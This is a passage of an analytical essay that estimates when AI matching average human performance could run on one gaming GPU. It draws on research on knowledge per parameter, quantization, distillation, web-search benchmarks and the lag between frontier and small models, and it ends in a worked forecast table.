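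*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program gave each person a name, then picked a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. Because the choices are random, the amount of information in them is easy to calculate. Picking one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits, and picking one of 67,200 birth dates takes about 16. One person's details come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

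They trained small models from scratch on these biographies and nothing else. The probability a model gives to the right answer shows how much doubt it still has about each detail. Leaving out the names, the calculation is

bits per parameter = people × (bits per person − bits of doubt left) ÷ parameters

Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and the number and width of their layers made almost no difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

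A model can recite a biography without being able to answer questions about it, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. The models could use nearly everything they had stored, with a modest loss in those filled to capacity. This worked because the training text described each person in many different ways. In earlier experiments, models trained on only one wording of each biography could recite it but answer almost no questions about it.

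Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings instead of biographies in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits that a model could only memorise. They gave each model more strings until the amount it stored levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision did not help the models memorise more.

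Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 may come from what the two teams count. A model that reads biographies also has to learn English sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li give it no credit for that. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the two figures give

32 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 8 GB

32 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 14.4 GB

Both results are large extrapolations, since the largest models measured had about 500 million and 20 million parameters, respectively. If the results hold, such a model has room for at least eight times the 1 GB that Byrnes allows for a person's language-like knowledge.

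Eight gigabytes would hold the details of 1.3 billion imaginary people, so there seems to be plenty of space for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate assumes that the roughly 20 billion words in these sources contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 0.7 bits per word, which they believe but did not measure.

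The bigger difficulty is that obscure facts rarely appear 1,000 times in a model's training text. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated the web by drawing seven eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in it. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the added biographies. A 20-fold loss would leave a model with 32 billion parameters storing 0.2 GB instead of 4 GB. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, and the researchers suggest that labelling web pages with their domain names would have a similar effect. The number of rare facts a small model knows therefore depends on its training text as well as its size.

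### Testing models on obscure facts

Tests with invented people can't show how much of their capacity real models have used. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions about real facts, divided into seven tiers of obscurity. The hard questions cover facts such as the founding years of little-known museums and the research fields of computer scientists whose work has been cited only 10 to 50 times. Li used 93 of the models, all open-weight and of known size, to relate score to parameter count.

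Every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the fitted line, a typical 32-billion-parameter model scores about 48%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use for each token, so the memory that idle experts take up still holds useful knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with invented facts. Their models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

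The most important result for small models is that newer models know hardly more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, knowledge scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need a lot of reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit more reasoning into each parameter but not more facts.

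Part of the link with size comes from the way Li chose the questions. He sorted them using six models of increasing size and dropped about 15% because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. But scores on SimpleQA, which OpenAI wrote, also rise with size and gain only 0.03 points a month, though just ten models had both a known size and a published score.

Interpreting the 48% score also requires a human comparison, which Li doesn't provide. Few adults could name the research field of an obscure computer scientist, so an average person would presumably do very badly on this test. The missing facts matter much more when a model is compared with an expert in the expert's own field. An average adult knows a great deal about their family, workplace and home town that no model has read, but a larger model wouldn't know those things either.

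### What lower precision costs

The measurements of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter come from models at 16-bit precision, but a 32-billion-parameter model on a gaming card would normally run at about 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits after training caused almost no loss of stored knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, which would lower the 32-billion-parameter model's capacity from 8 GB to 2.8 GB.

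Ordinary tests show much smaller losses at 4 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lost an average of 1.36 points across a set of reasoning tests, but it calls 3 bits risky because the losses there were large. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that general scores usually changed little, while scores on hard reasoning tests dropped more. Larger models lost less. Most of the 4-bit losses for Qwen3-30B on reasoning tests were under 4 points, but Qwen3-4B lost heavily on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

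These results seem to conflict, because knowledge appears to suffer badly at 4 bits in the tests with invented biographies but hardly at all in the general tests. A likely explanation is that Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models to the limit, while general tests cover facts that appeared many times in training and were stored robustly. Rare facts may well disappear first without anyone noticing. Allen-Zhu and Li also used only one rounding method, and they suggest that a good 4-bit model may need to be trained at low precision.

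Among commonly tested abilities, long chains of reasoning get worse before general knowledge does, because small errors add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that falls to 61%. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the true loss is smaller.

Long documents are another weak point for quantized models. According to *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025), they got worse at finding information in a text as the text got longer, and in some languages the loss was up to five times as large as in English. This is a problem for owners of gaming cards, who quantize models partly to make room for a longer context.

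Below 4 bits, simple rounding soon becomes a bad bargain. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average scores on eight tests of common sense and simple science for MobileLLM, a family of small models designed for phones:

| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 47.5 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| 350 million | 54.4 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
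| 600 million | 57.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| 1 billion | 61.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 |

Random guessing would score about 35 on these tests. At 2 bits, the largest model in the table does worse than the smallest does at 4 bits, even though the larger model takes four times as much memory. For a fixed amount of memory, a smaller model at 4 bits is therefore a better choice than a larger one that rounding has badly damaged.

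### Teaching a small model to reason

Developers mainly use two methods to make small models reason better. In distillation, a large model writes out worked solutions, and the small model learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that always fails learns nothing from reinforcement learning, so developers often distil first. Both methods mostly teach habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result, and neither is meant to add many facts.

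Training can also repair the damage from quantization. A model trained with its parameters already at low precision can learn to compensate for the rounding, often by imitating its original version. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compares models trained this way with models that were only rounded.

| Model | Precision | Test | Rounded only | Retrained |
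|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 bits | Average of reasoning tests | 12.6% | 31.7% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 2 bits | MATH-500 | 3.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 bits | MATH-500 | 4.8% | 78.3% |

A model with four billion parameters at 2 bits each takes up about 1 GB, yet it can solve more than three quarters of these problems, which most adults couldn't do. This is strong evidence that at least some kinds of reasoning take very little memory. But the problems have been public for years, and similar ones are easy to find for training. The same model scored only 22.8% on 120 AIME problems. Even at 3 bits, its average score after retraining was 8 points below the original model's.

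*ThinkBit* (October 2026) reports better results. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on AIME problems at no more than 2.6 bits per parameter, so it took up less than 3 GB. At that precision, the weights of a 98-billion-parameter model would just fill a gaming card's memory.

However, the retraining text in this experiment included a lot of reasoning, and the gains were uneven. Ternary Bonsai, a rival set of compressed models, did much worse at mathematics but kept more of its other abilities. At 1.7 billion parameters, it scored 27 points lower on MATH-500 but higher on the non-reasoning tests. A developer who compresses a model this far partly chooses which abilities to save, so a high mathematics score is weak evidence that the model kept its other abilities.

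Distillation can also teach bad habits. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes an attempt to improve a 27-billion-parameter model on 89 command-line tasks by training it on another model's work. The new version explored more before settling on a solution, which sometimes helped. When it couldn't find one, it tended to keep exploring until it ran out of time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new version had a one-hour limit and the original had three hours.

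### Thinking longer instead of being bigger

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so a small model can do more arithmetic by writing more tokens. If it writes ten times as many tokens as a dense model ten times its size, the two do about the same amount of arithmetic. The tokens also store intermediate results, so a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one go can write down the partial products and add them up.

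Thinking before answering only helps if the model can work out the answer from something it already knows. It can't produce the opening year of a bridge that the model never learned about. Li compared 30 pairs of models, with and without thinking before they answered. Thinking raised the score on obscure facts by an average of 2.3 points, but results ranged from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. Some models probably lost points because thinking made them more willing to admit that they didn't know. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts, which a model may have stored but can't immediately recall, and it vanished for the most obscure ones.

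Thinking also takes time. In *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation*, a user measured 35 tokens a second for Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about half a minute, 10,000 take almost five minutes and 30,000 take 14 minutes. An exam with 100 questions, answered one at a time with 10,000 tokens each, would take about eight hours. The speed fell to about 10 tokens a second when other software was using the card and four of the model's layers had to move to the computer's ordinary memory.

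Quantization speeds up reasoning less than you would expect from the smaller file. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* found that low-precision models tend to write more tokens before they answer. If halving the file size doubles the tokens generated per second but the model writes 30% more tokens, it finishes only about one and a half times as fast.

### Looking things up

If reasoning compresses well and facts don't, an obvious solution is to keep the reasoning on the GPU and fetch facts when the model needs them. Karpathy's "cognitive core" is a version of this idea. A popular piece of evidence for it is a 2026 claim that Qwen3.6-27B, running on one RTX 3090 with web search, scored 95.7% on SimpleQA. The model fits on that card when quantized. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, ran a quantized copy that takes up 16.8 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the original.

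The score comes from Local Deep Research, a project whose free software lets a model search the web, read what it finds and search again. The original record is a row in the project's results table, *ldr benchmarks*. On 1 May 2026, a contributor reported 287 correct answers out of 300, at an average of 1 minute 54 seconds per question. The project mentions the RTX 3090 in its description of itself, which HotRepo's *local-deep-research* reproduces. It is plausible that the test ran on that card, but the row doesn't confirm it because the columns for the GPU and the quantization are blank.

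The same table has results for other models that used the same search service and the same general method:

| Model | Score with search | Questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 May | 95.7% | 300 | 1 min 54 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10 May | 94.8% | 500 | 2 min 28 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 200 | 1 min 18 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.3% | 300 | 6 min 25 s |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85% | 346 | 31 s |
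| Gemma 4 26B | 73.1% | 300 | 24 s |

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to test memory, but here the model was free to look everything up. The score therefore measures how well the whole system finds and recognises a short fact on the web, rather than what the model knows. It is also little evidence of reasoning ability, since most of the questions need only one fact.

The search software may account for much of the result. According to Good First Issue's *local-deep-research*, the project already claimed about 95% in 2025 with GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model. The choice of model still matters, since Gemma 4 26B got only 73%, perhaps because it spent so little time on each question.

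The 95.7% score is approximate. With 300 questions, the margin of error runs from about 93% to 97%. Qwen3.6-27B also graded its own answers. It could see the correct ones, which makes this more reasonable, but a different grader would be more convincing. Local Deep Research's *Community Benchmarks* warns that contributors report their own results, that AI graders get about 1% of answers wrong, and that the public SimpleQA questions may have been in the models' training data. A web search could also find a page containing the questions and answers. These problems are unlikely to explain a score this high, and the second run gave nearly the same result.

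Every run in the table also used Serper, a commercial web search service, so the system wasn't fully local. An offline library would be an easy replacement. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text, which fits on any modern disk, and the software can already search a user's own documents. A test with an offline library would show much more clearly what one machine can do, but the score would probably be lower because many SimpleQA answers are too obscure for an encyclopedia.

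Models differ more on harder searches. The project's table also covers xbench-DeepSearch, whose questions took these systems about nine minutes each. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 91% on SimpleQA but 59% on this test. A version of Qwen3.6 listed only as "latest" scored 95.7% and 77%. Its lead grew from about 5 points to 18, which is large enough to be real even though each model answered only 100 questions. With search, small models are almost equal at finding one fact, but they still differ in how well they plan a search and combine the results.

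### Does understanding need stored knowledge?

The optimistic conclusion is that one GPU already has enough memory for general intelligence, because reasoning takes up little space and search can supply the facts. The evidence for the claim about reasoning is good, at least in mathematics, where a 3 GB model can do better than most people. The evidence for the claim about search is also good when the question makes clear what to look for.

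The opposing view is that looking facts up can't fully replace knowing them, because people have to know that something exists before they can search for it. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't look it up, and probably won't notice when two harmless symptoms point to it. Understanding an ordinary conversation also takes hundreds of small facts about money, weather and what annoys people, and nobody could stop to search for each one. Fetched text also fills the context, takes time to read and relies on the long-document skills that quantization weakens.

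Experiments by Morris and colleagues offer some support for the idea that a model can reason well without remembering much. Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then got better at predicting text they hadn't seen. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to find patterns that many passages share. Modern small models reach this point early in training. The researchers mention one with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 TB of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could memorise at 3.6 bits per parameter. But the shared patterns include a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that is short of space still learns more than how to reason.

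The disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge has to stay in the model. To match an average person, a model probably needs only a modest amount. Common facts appear thousands of times in training data, which makes them the easiest to store. Li's second tier consists of questions that a model with about 7 billion parameters answers correctly, and such a model takes up under 4 GB at 4 bits. Matching an expert is much harder, because experts rely on rare facts that small models lack and may fail to search for.

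None of these experiments separates knowledge from reasoning cleanly. A direct test would be to train two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one on text with most of the specific facts removed, then give both the same offline library and the same unfamiliar problems. If the second model did as well as the first, that would strongly support the idea of a small reasoning core.

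## How fast frontier performance reaches a single GPU

Most near-term dates for a single-GPU system come from adding two numbers. A forecaster estimates when the best AI of any size will reach the human standard, then adds the time that a model small enough for one GPU usually takes to catch up:

single-GPU date = frontier date + lag

This method accounts for software, which estimates based on the brain leave out, because a forecast of when frontier AI will reach a given level already covers both hardware and software. The lag between the frontier and a single GPU is also easier to check than most inputs to an AI forecast, because small models have been catching up with large ones for years.

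### Epoch AI's measurement

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for the best gaming card of the day, first working out which models would fit on it. It assumed 4-bit quantization at 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 7 GB of memory for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. Under these assumptions, an RTX 4090 with 24 GB can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold one of about 40 billion.

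They then compared the best small models with the best models of any size on four measures. The first two are exams, GPQA Diamond (the graduate-level science questions from the previous section) and MMLU-Pro (which covers many subjects). The third, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a composite that includes both exams, so these three measures overlap. On the fourth, LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each measure, the researchers fitted one straight line to the small models' record scores and another to the frontier models' record scores, then calculated how far apart the lines were in time.

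| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 75%. It was also within two points of o1 on MMLU-Pro and the composite index.

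Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LMArena fits this explanation, since developers can't prepare models for questions that users make up on the spot. However, LMArena voters also reward a pleasant style, and small models were gaining 125 points a year there, against 80 for the frontier. These rates can't both continue for long, because small models would eventually overtake the best models of any size, which is impossible by definition.

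The memory assumptions also favor the small models. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the memory needed for context to about 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, fewer than EXAONE 4.0 has. But Epoch AI assumes over three times as much memory per token as the example in the first section, so a model that uses less could still fit.

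Quantization probably also adds a little to the lag. Epoch AI took its scores from testing firms and developers, who presumably ran most of the models at higher precision than 4 bits. Frontier scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2.7 points a month between May 2024 and July 2025, so a small model that lost 4 points to quantization would be about six weeks further behind.

### The lag in 2026

The August 2025 study is now over a year old, so we extend it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The next table lists some of the strongest models that fit on a gaming card at 4 bits, each with the first model of any size that scored at least as high.

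| Small model | Released | Score | First to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

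The best small model of April 2026, Qwen 3.6, was therefore about a year behind the frontier, compared with eight months for gpt-oss-20b the previous summer. The lag has probably grown by a few months, but the data are also consistent with no change. OpenAI's o1-mini scored only 0.2 points below gpt-oss-20b, and if that counts as a match, the earlier lag was 11 months. Epoch AI's 90% range for Qwen 3.6 is 142.1 to 148.1, which corresponds to a lag of 10 to 15 months on the frontier trend.

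It is less clear whether the lag has stayed the same since April. If it were still 12 months, a gaming card should have been able to run a model scoring 150 by August 2026, a year after GPT-5. Epoch AI's list has no model released after April whose name shows that it is small enough. But the list gives a model's size only when it is part of the name, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its benchmarking under-represents small open models. Small models are also released in bursts, so the gap widens between releases even when the long-run lag stays the same. On 1 September, the best small model on the list matched a frontier score from over 16 months earlier.

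Ahmad Osman forecasts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach that level, in November 2025, and OpenAI's models passed it soon afterwards. A gaming card would run such a model in November 2026 if the lag is 12 months, or in November 2027 if it is 24. Osman was right to call his date conservative, at least by this measure.

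### Why small models improve

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined the pattern behind Osman's forecast. They measured what they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. To find the reference sizes, the researchers trained a series of models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters. Most models this small do little better than guess on the tests, so their scores provide almost no information. The researchers instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers, then used established open models to work out how those probabilities translate into scores.

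They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The density of the best model grew by about 0.7% a day, which means that it doubled every 3.3 months:

ln 2 ÷ 0.007 per day ≈ 99 days

For example, MiniCPM came out in February 2024, four months after Mistral 7B, and performed at least as well with 2.4 billion parameters, 35% as many as Mistral 7B. The researchers caution that the growth rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models they choose.

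If the law holds, it also gives a formula for the lag:

lag = 3.3 months × log₂(size of the frontier model ÷ largest size that fits on the card)

GPT-4 offers a rough test of the formula. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as Epoch AI estimates, matching it with 28 billion would take six halvings of the parameter count, or 20 months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Gemma 2 27B passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 after 12 months. Phi-4 was the first small model on the list to pass the higher-scoring March 2023 version, after 21 months. The formula is therefore roughly right, but the two versions of GPT-4 differ too much for a precise test.

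The formula also implies that the lag grows by 3.3 months each time frontier models double in size, unless the card's memory doubles too.

#### How much memory matters

Memory on NVIDIA's top gaming card has grown by an average of only about 6% a year, from 24 GB in 2020 and 2022 to 32 GB in 2025. In Epoch AI's study, the last upgrade raised the size of the largest model the card could run from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters. According to the densing law, a 28-billion-parameter model could match a 40-billion-parameter one after only about seven more weeks of software progress. Nearly all of the improvement on gaming cards has therefore come from better models rather than more memory.

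Larger cards seem to shorten the lag by less than the densing law implies. A Blackwell Ultra chip has nine times the memory of an RTX 5090, which under the law would be worth over 10 months. In February 2026, Alibaba released hosted versions of two Qwen 3.5 models, one with 397 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. At 4 bits, the larger model needs about 199 GB and fits on a Blackwell Ultra chip, while the smaller one fits on a gaming card. Epoch AI scores the larger model at 147.2 and the smaller one at 144.0. The frontier advances by that much in less than three months, whereas the law would predict almost a year for an elevenfold difference in size.

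This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their ranges overlap. The smaller model may also have learned from a larger one, which would narrow the gap. But if the result is typical, choosing a data-centre chip instead of a gaming card changes the forecast by only months.

The densing law doesn't hold for recall of obscure facts. Li calculated that it predicts models of a fixed size will gain 1.29 percentage points a month on such facts, ten times the gain he measured. On his fitted line, matching GPT-5.5's score would take roughly 4.6 trillion parameters, or 2.3 TB at 4 bits, give or take a factor of about three. The lag on rare facts is therefore more than 24 months, and a model on a single GPU won't catch up until the GPU has far more memory or the model looks the facts up.

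#### Falling prices

Prices provide separate evidence of how quickly models become more efficient to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

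Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. After they also adjusted for cheaper hardware, about a threefold improvement a year remained. Prices fell much faster at higher performance levels, by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7 for the lowest.

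Meanwhile, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models became larger and wrote more tokens before answering. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running a model fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. Holding the cost fixed slowed progress much less in mathematics and software engineering. A single GPU can do only a limited amount of computation, so it can't match part of the frontier's progress until models become more efficient.

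Price is an imperfect guide to what fits on a single GPU, though, because it mostly reflects computation. A mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run but need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. In the same data, these models were the cheapest way to get high scores, while dense models seemed to level off at about 60% on GPQA Diamond.

### Why efficiency estimates differ so much

Published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed an estimate to calculate whether AI research could accelerate itself, and found that existing ones differed by a factor of ten. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

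| What becomes cheaper | Improvement per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to a fixed performance, Epoch AI's estimate | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Training a model to a fixed performance, Dario Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6 months |
| Running a model at a fixed score, without hardware and competition effects | 3 times | 7½ months |
| Parameters needed for a fixed score | 12 times | 3.3 months |
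| Training a model to match an earlier one, including all later techniques | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the first three are similar by coincidence, and that the two figures for training are misleading.

His case against Epoch AI's figure relies on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier analysis had found that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones, one at a time. Together, the components they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient, and they estimate that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10.

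Most of the missing gains appeared only at larger scales. The biggest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. In small training runs, the Transformer matched the LSTM's results with about an eighth of the computation. For a harder target, it needed a 29th. At 2023 scale, the researchers attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data.

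A one-off invention can therefore look like steady progress. Suppose nobody improved the Transformer after 2018, but companies kept training larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow each year, so an analyst comparing each new model with an LSTM would record continuing efficiency gains. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to perhaps a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

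Byrnes finds Amodei's figure more puzzling and suspects that it counts some improvements twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, has trouble using them all efficiently and then fixes the problem, it may count the fix as better software as well as counting the extra chips. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and he admits that he has never trained language models and that Amodei knows far more about it.

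He accepts the threefold estimate for running models but attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too and reach scores that used to require a bigger model. This explanation is the most relevant to a single GPU, which has to run a model but not train it.

His claim is compatible with a result from Xiao and colleagues, who compared several distilled or otherwise compressed models with the originals and found that the smaller versions usually had lower density. A distilled model can make worse use of its parameters than its teacher and still be much better than any small model from the year before.

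The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year, come from an analysis of the least training computation needed to reach each score between 2023 and 2025. This method counts every advantage that later developers have, which can include longer reasoning, tuning to the benchmark, and learning from a larger model whose own training isn't counted. The rates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year, so both figures are very imprecise.

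These figures shouldn't be used directly to forecast what a gaming card will be able to run. A 60-fold fall in training computation doesn't mean that a model needs 60 times less memory to run. The lag is more useful because it measures the result itself, whatever the cause.

If Byrnes is right about distillation, small models mostly follow the frontier, so they can't keep improving at their recent rate for long after the frontier stops advancing. They would run out of better models to learn from. This is a good reason to forecast by adding a lag to a frontier date instead of extending the small-model trend alone.

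### A worked forecast

The table below combines three possible lags with the median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile of the Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI. Six months is about the shortest lag that Epoch AI measured, and 12 months matches the best small model of April 2026. A lag of 24 months allows for tuning to benchmarks and for the possibility that frontier models keep getting larger.

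| Frontier date | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: September 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Median: September 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| Late: November 2029 | May 2030 | November 2030 | November 2031 |

The central estimate is September 2028, and the estimates in the table range from March 2027 to November 2031. The frontier date matters more than the lag. Moving from the early to the late frontier date adds 38 months, compared with 18 for moving from the shortest to the longest lag. The table leaves out much of the uncertainty, because half the probability in the Metaculus forecast falls outside the early and late frontier dates.

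These dates are for the four Metaculus tests, and an easier standard gives an earlier date. The best small models of April 2026 were about level with the frontier models of April 2025, so if a frontier model had passed the average person on some written test by April 2025, a model running on a gaming card can probably do so now.

The calculation assumes that the lag is the same for abilities that benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI measured the lag mainly on questions with short answers. Nobody has measured how long small models take to catch up at learning an unfamiliar game, remembering a conversation from last week or holding up under two hours of questioning by a sceptical judge. The lag could be longer for abilities that depend on rare knowledge or a very long context, because both need memory. It could be shorter for reasoning, which seems to compress well into small models.

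The frontier date and the lag may also depend on each other. If companies reach the human standard early by building much larger models, the lag will be longer. If they get there through a better method that works at any size, small models could follow within weeks.

### What could lengthen the lag

#### Companies might stop releasing models

A gaming card can run a frontier-like model only if somebody trains a small one and publishes its weights. Companies do this voluntarily and could stop for commercial or safety reasons. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) points out that if the lag behind the frontier is under a year, any frontier ability will soon be widely available without restrictions, which makes regulation harder. A government concerned about this could restrict open weights.

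A single company leaving the field would probably matter less. The small models in Epoch AI's 2025 study came from more than a dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and LG. If Alibaba had not released Qwen 3.6 in April 2026, Gemma 4 would have been the best small model in the table above, and the lag would have been 15 months instead of 12. If every major developer stopped releasing small models, the lag would grow by a month every month, except for any progress hobbyists made with existing models.

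A ban on distilling other companies' models would slow some developers, but not those that own a large model, such as OpenAI and Google, which can use their largest models to train their small ones. Companies would also still have small models internally even if nobody published them. An unreleased model that ran on one GPU and was smarter than an average person would satisfy the question as literally worded, but outsiders could not check.

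#### Memory could become scarce or stop growing

Slow growth in GPU memory matters less than it seems, because small models have improved so much without more memory. If the densing law holds, each year's 6% increase in memory is worth about eight days of software progress. Gaming cards could then stay at 32 GB for the rest of the decade and add at most a couple of months to the lag.

This reply holds only while models can keep shrinking. The densing law can't continue forever, since a model with a hundred parameters will never hold a conversation. Evidence on how much a parameter can store suggests that factual knowledge has already stopped becoming more compact. If reasoning reaches a similar limit, memory will become the main constraint, and a card's memory takes about 12 years to double at 6% growth a year.

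The memory-chip shortage affects who can afford a card more than whether a model can run on one. If the densing law holds, someone who can afford only half the memory would wait another 3.3 months for an equally good model. The shortage could have a larger effect if it makes training more expensive and delays the date when frontier models reach a given level, but the lag between frontier models and a single GPU might not change.

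#### Hardware gains might be ending

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on quantization, makes a broader case against expecting better hardware in his December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that fundamental gains in GPU performance per dollar ended around 2018. He attributes later improvements to features that designers can add only once, such as circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic at 16, 8 and then 4 bits. He thinks few such features remain.

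Precision is his clearest example. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 lets a card hold a model four times as large, but another fourfold gain would mean storing each parameter in a single bit. Byrnes also says that quantization can't go below 1 bit.

If Dettmers is right, the frontier date is more likely to slip than the lag is to grow. Companies have relied on much more computation to improve their largest models, and without better chips each further step would cost them more. Small models have made most of their gains on almost unchanged gaming cards, so they could keep catching up for a while. A slower frontier might shorten the lag, because small models would have more time to learn from each generation of large ones. The single-GPU date, which is the frontier date plus the lag, could still be much later, because a shorter lag doesn't help until a frontier model reaches the human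 standard.

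## Tests of single-GPU systems against people

Models that run on a single GPU trail the frontier by about a year, so they may already outscore the average person on some tests. Confirming this requires a measured score for people and a higher score for a model that fits on one GPU. Many well-known tests lack one or the other, and the people tested range from members of the public to specialist scientists.

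### Exams

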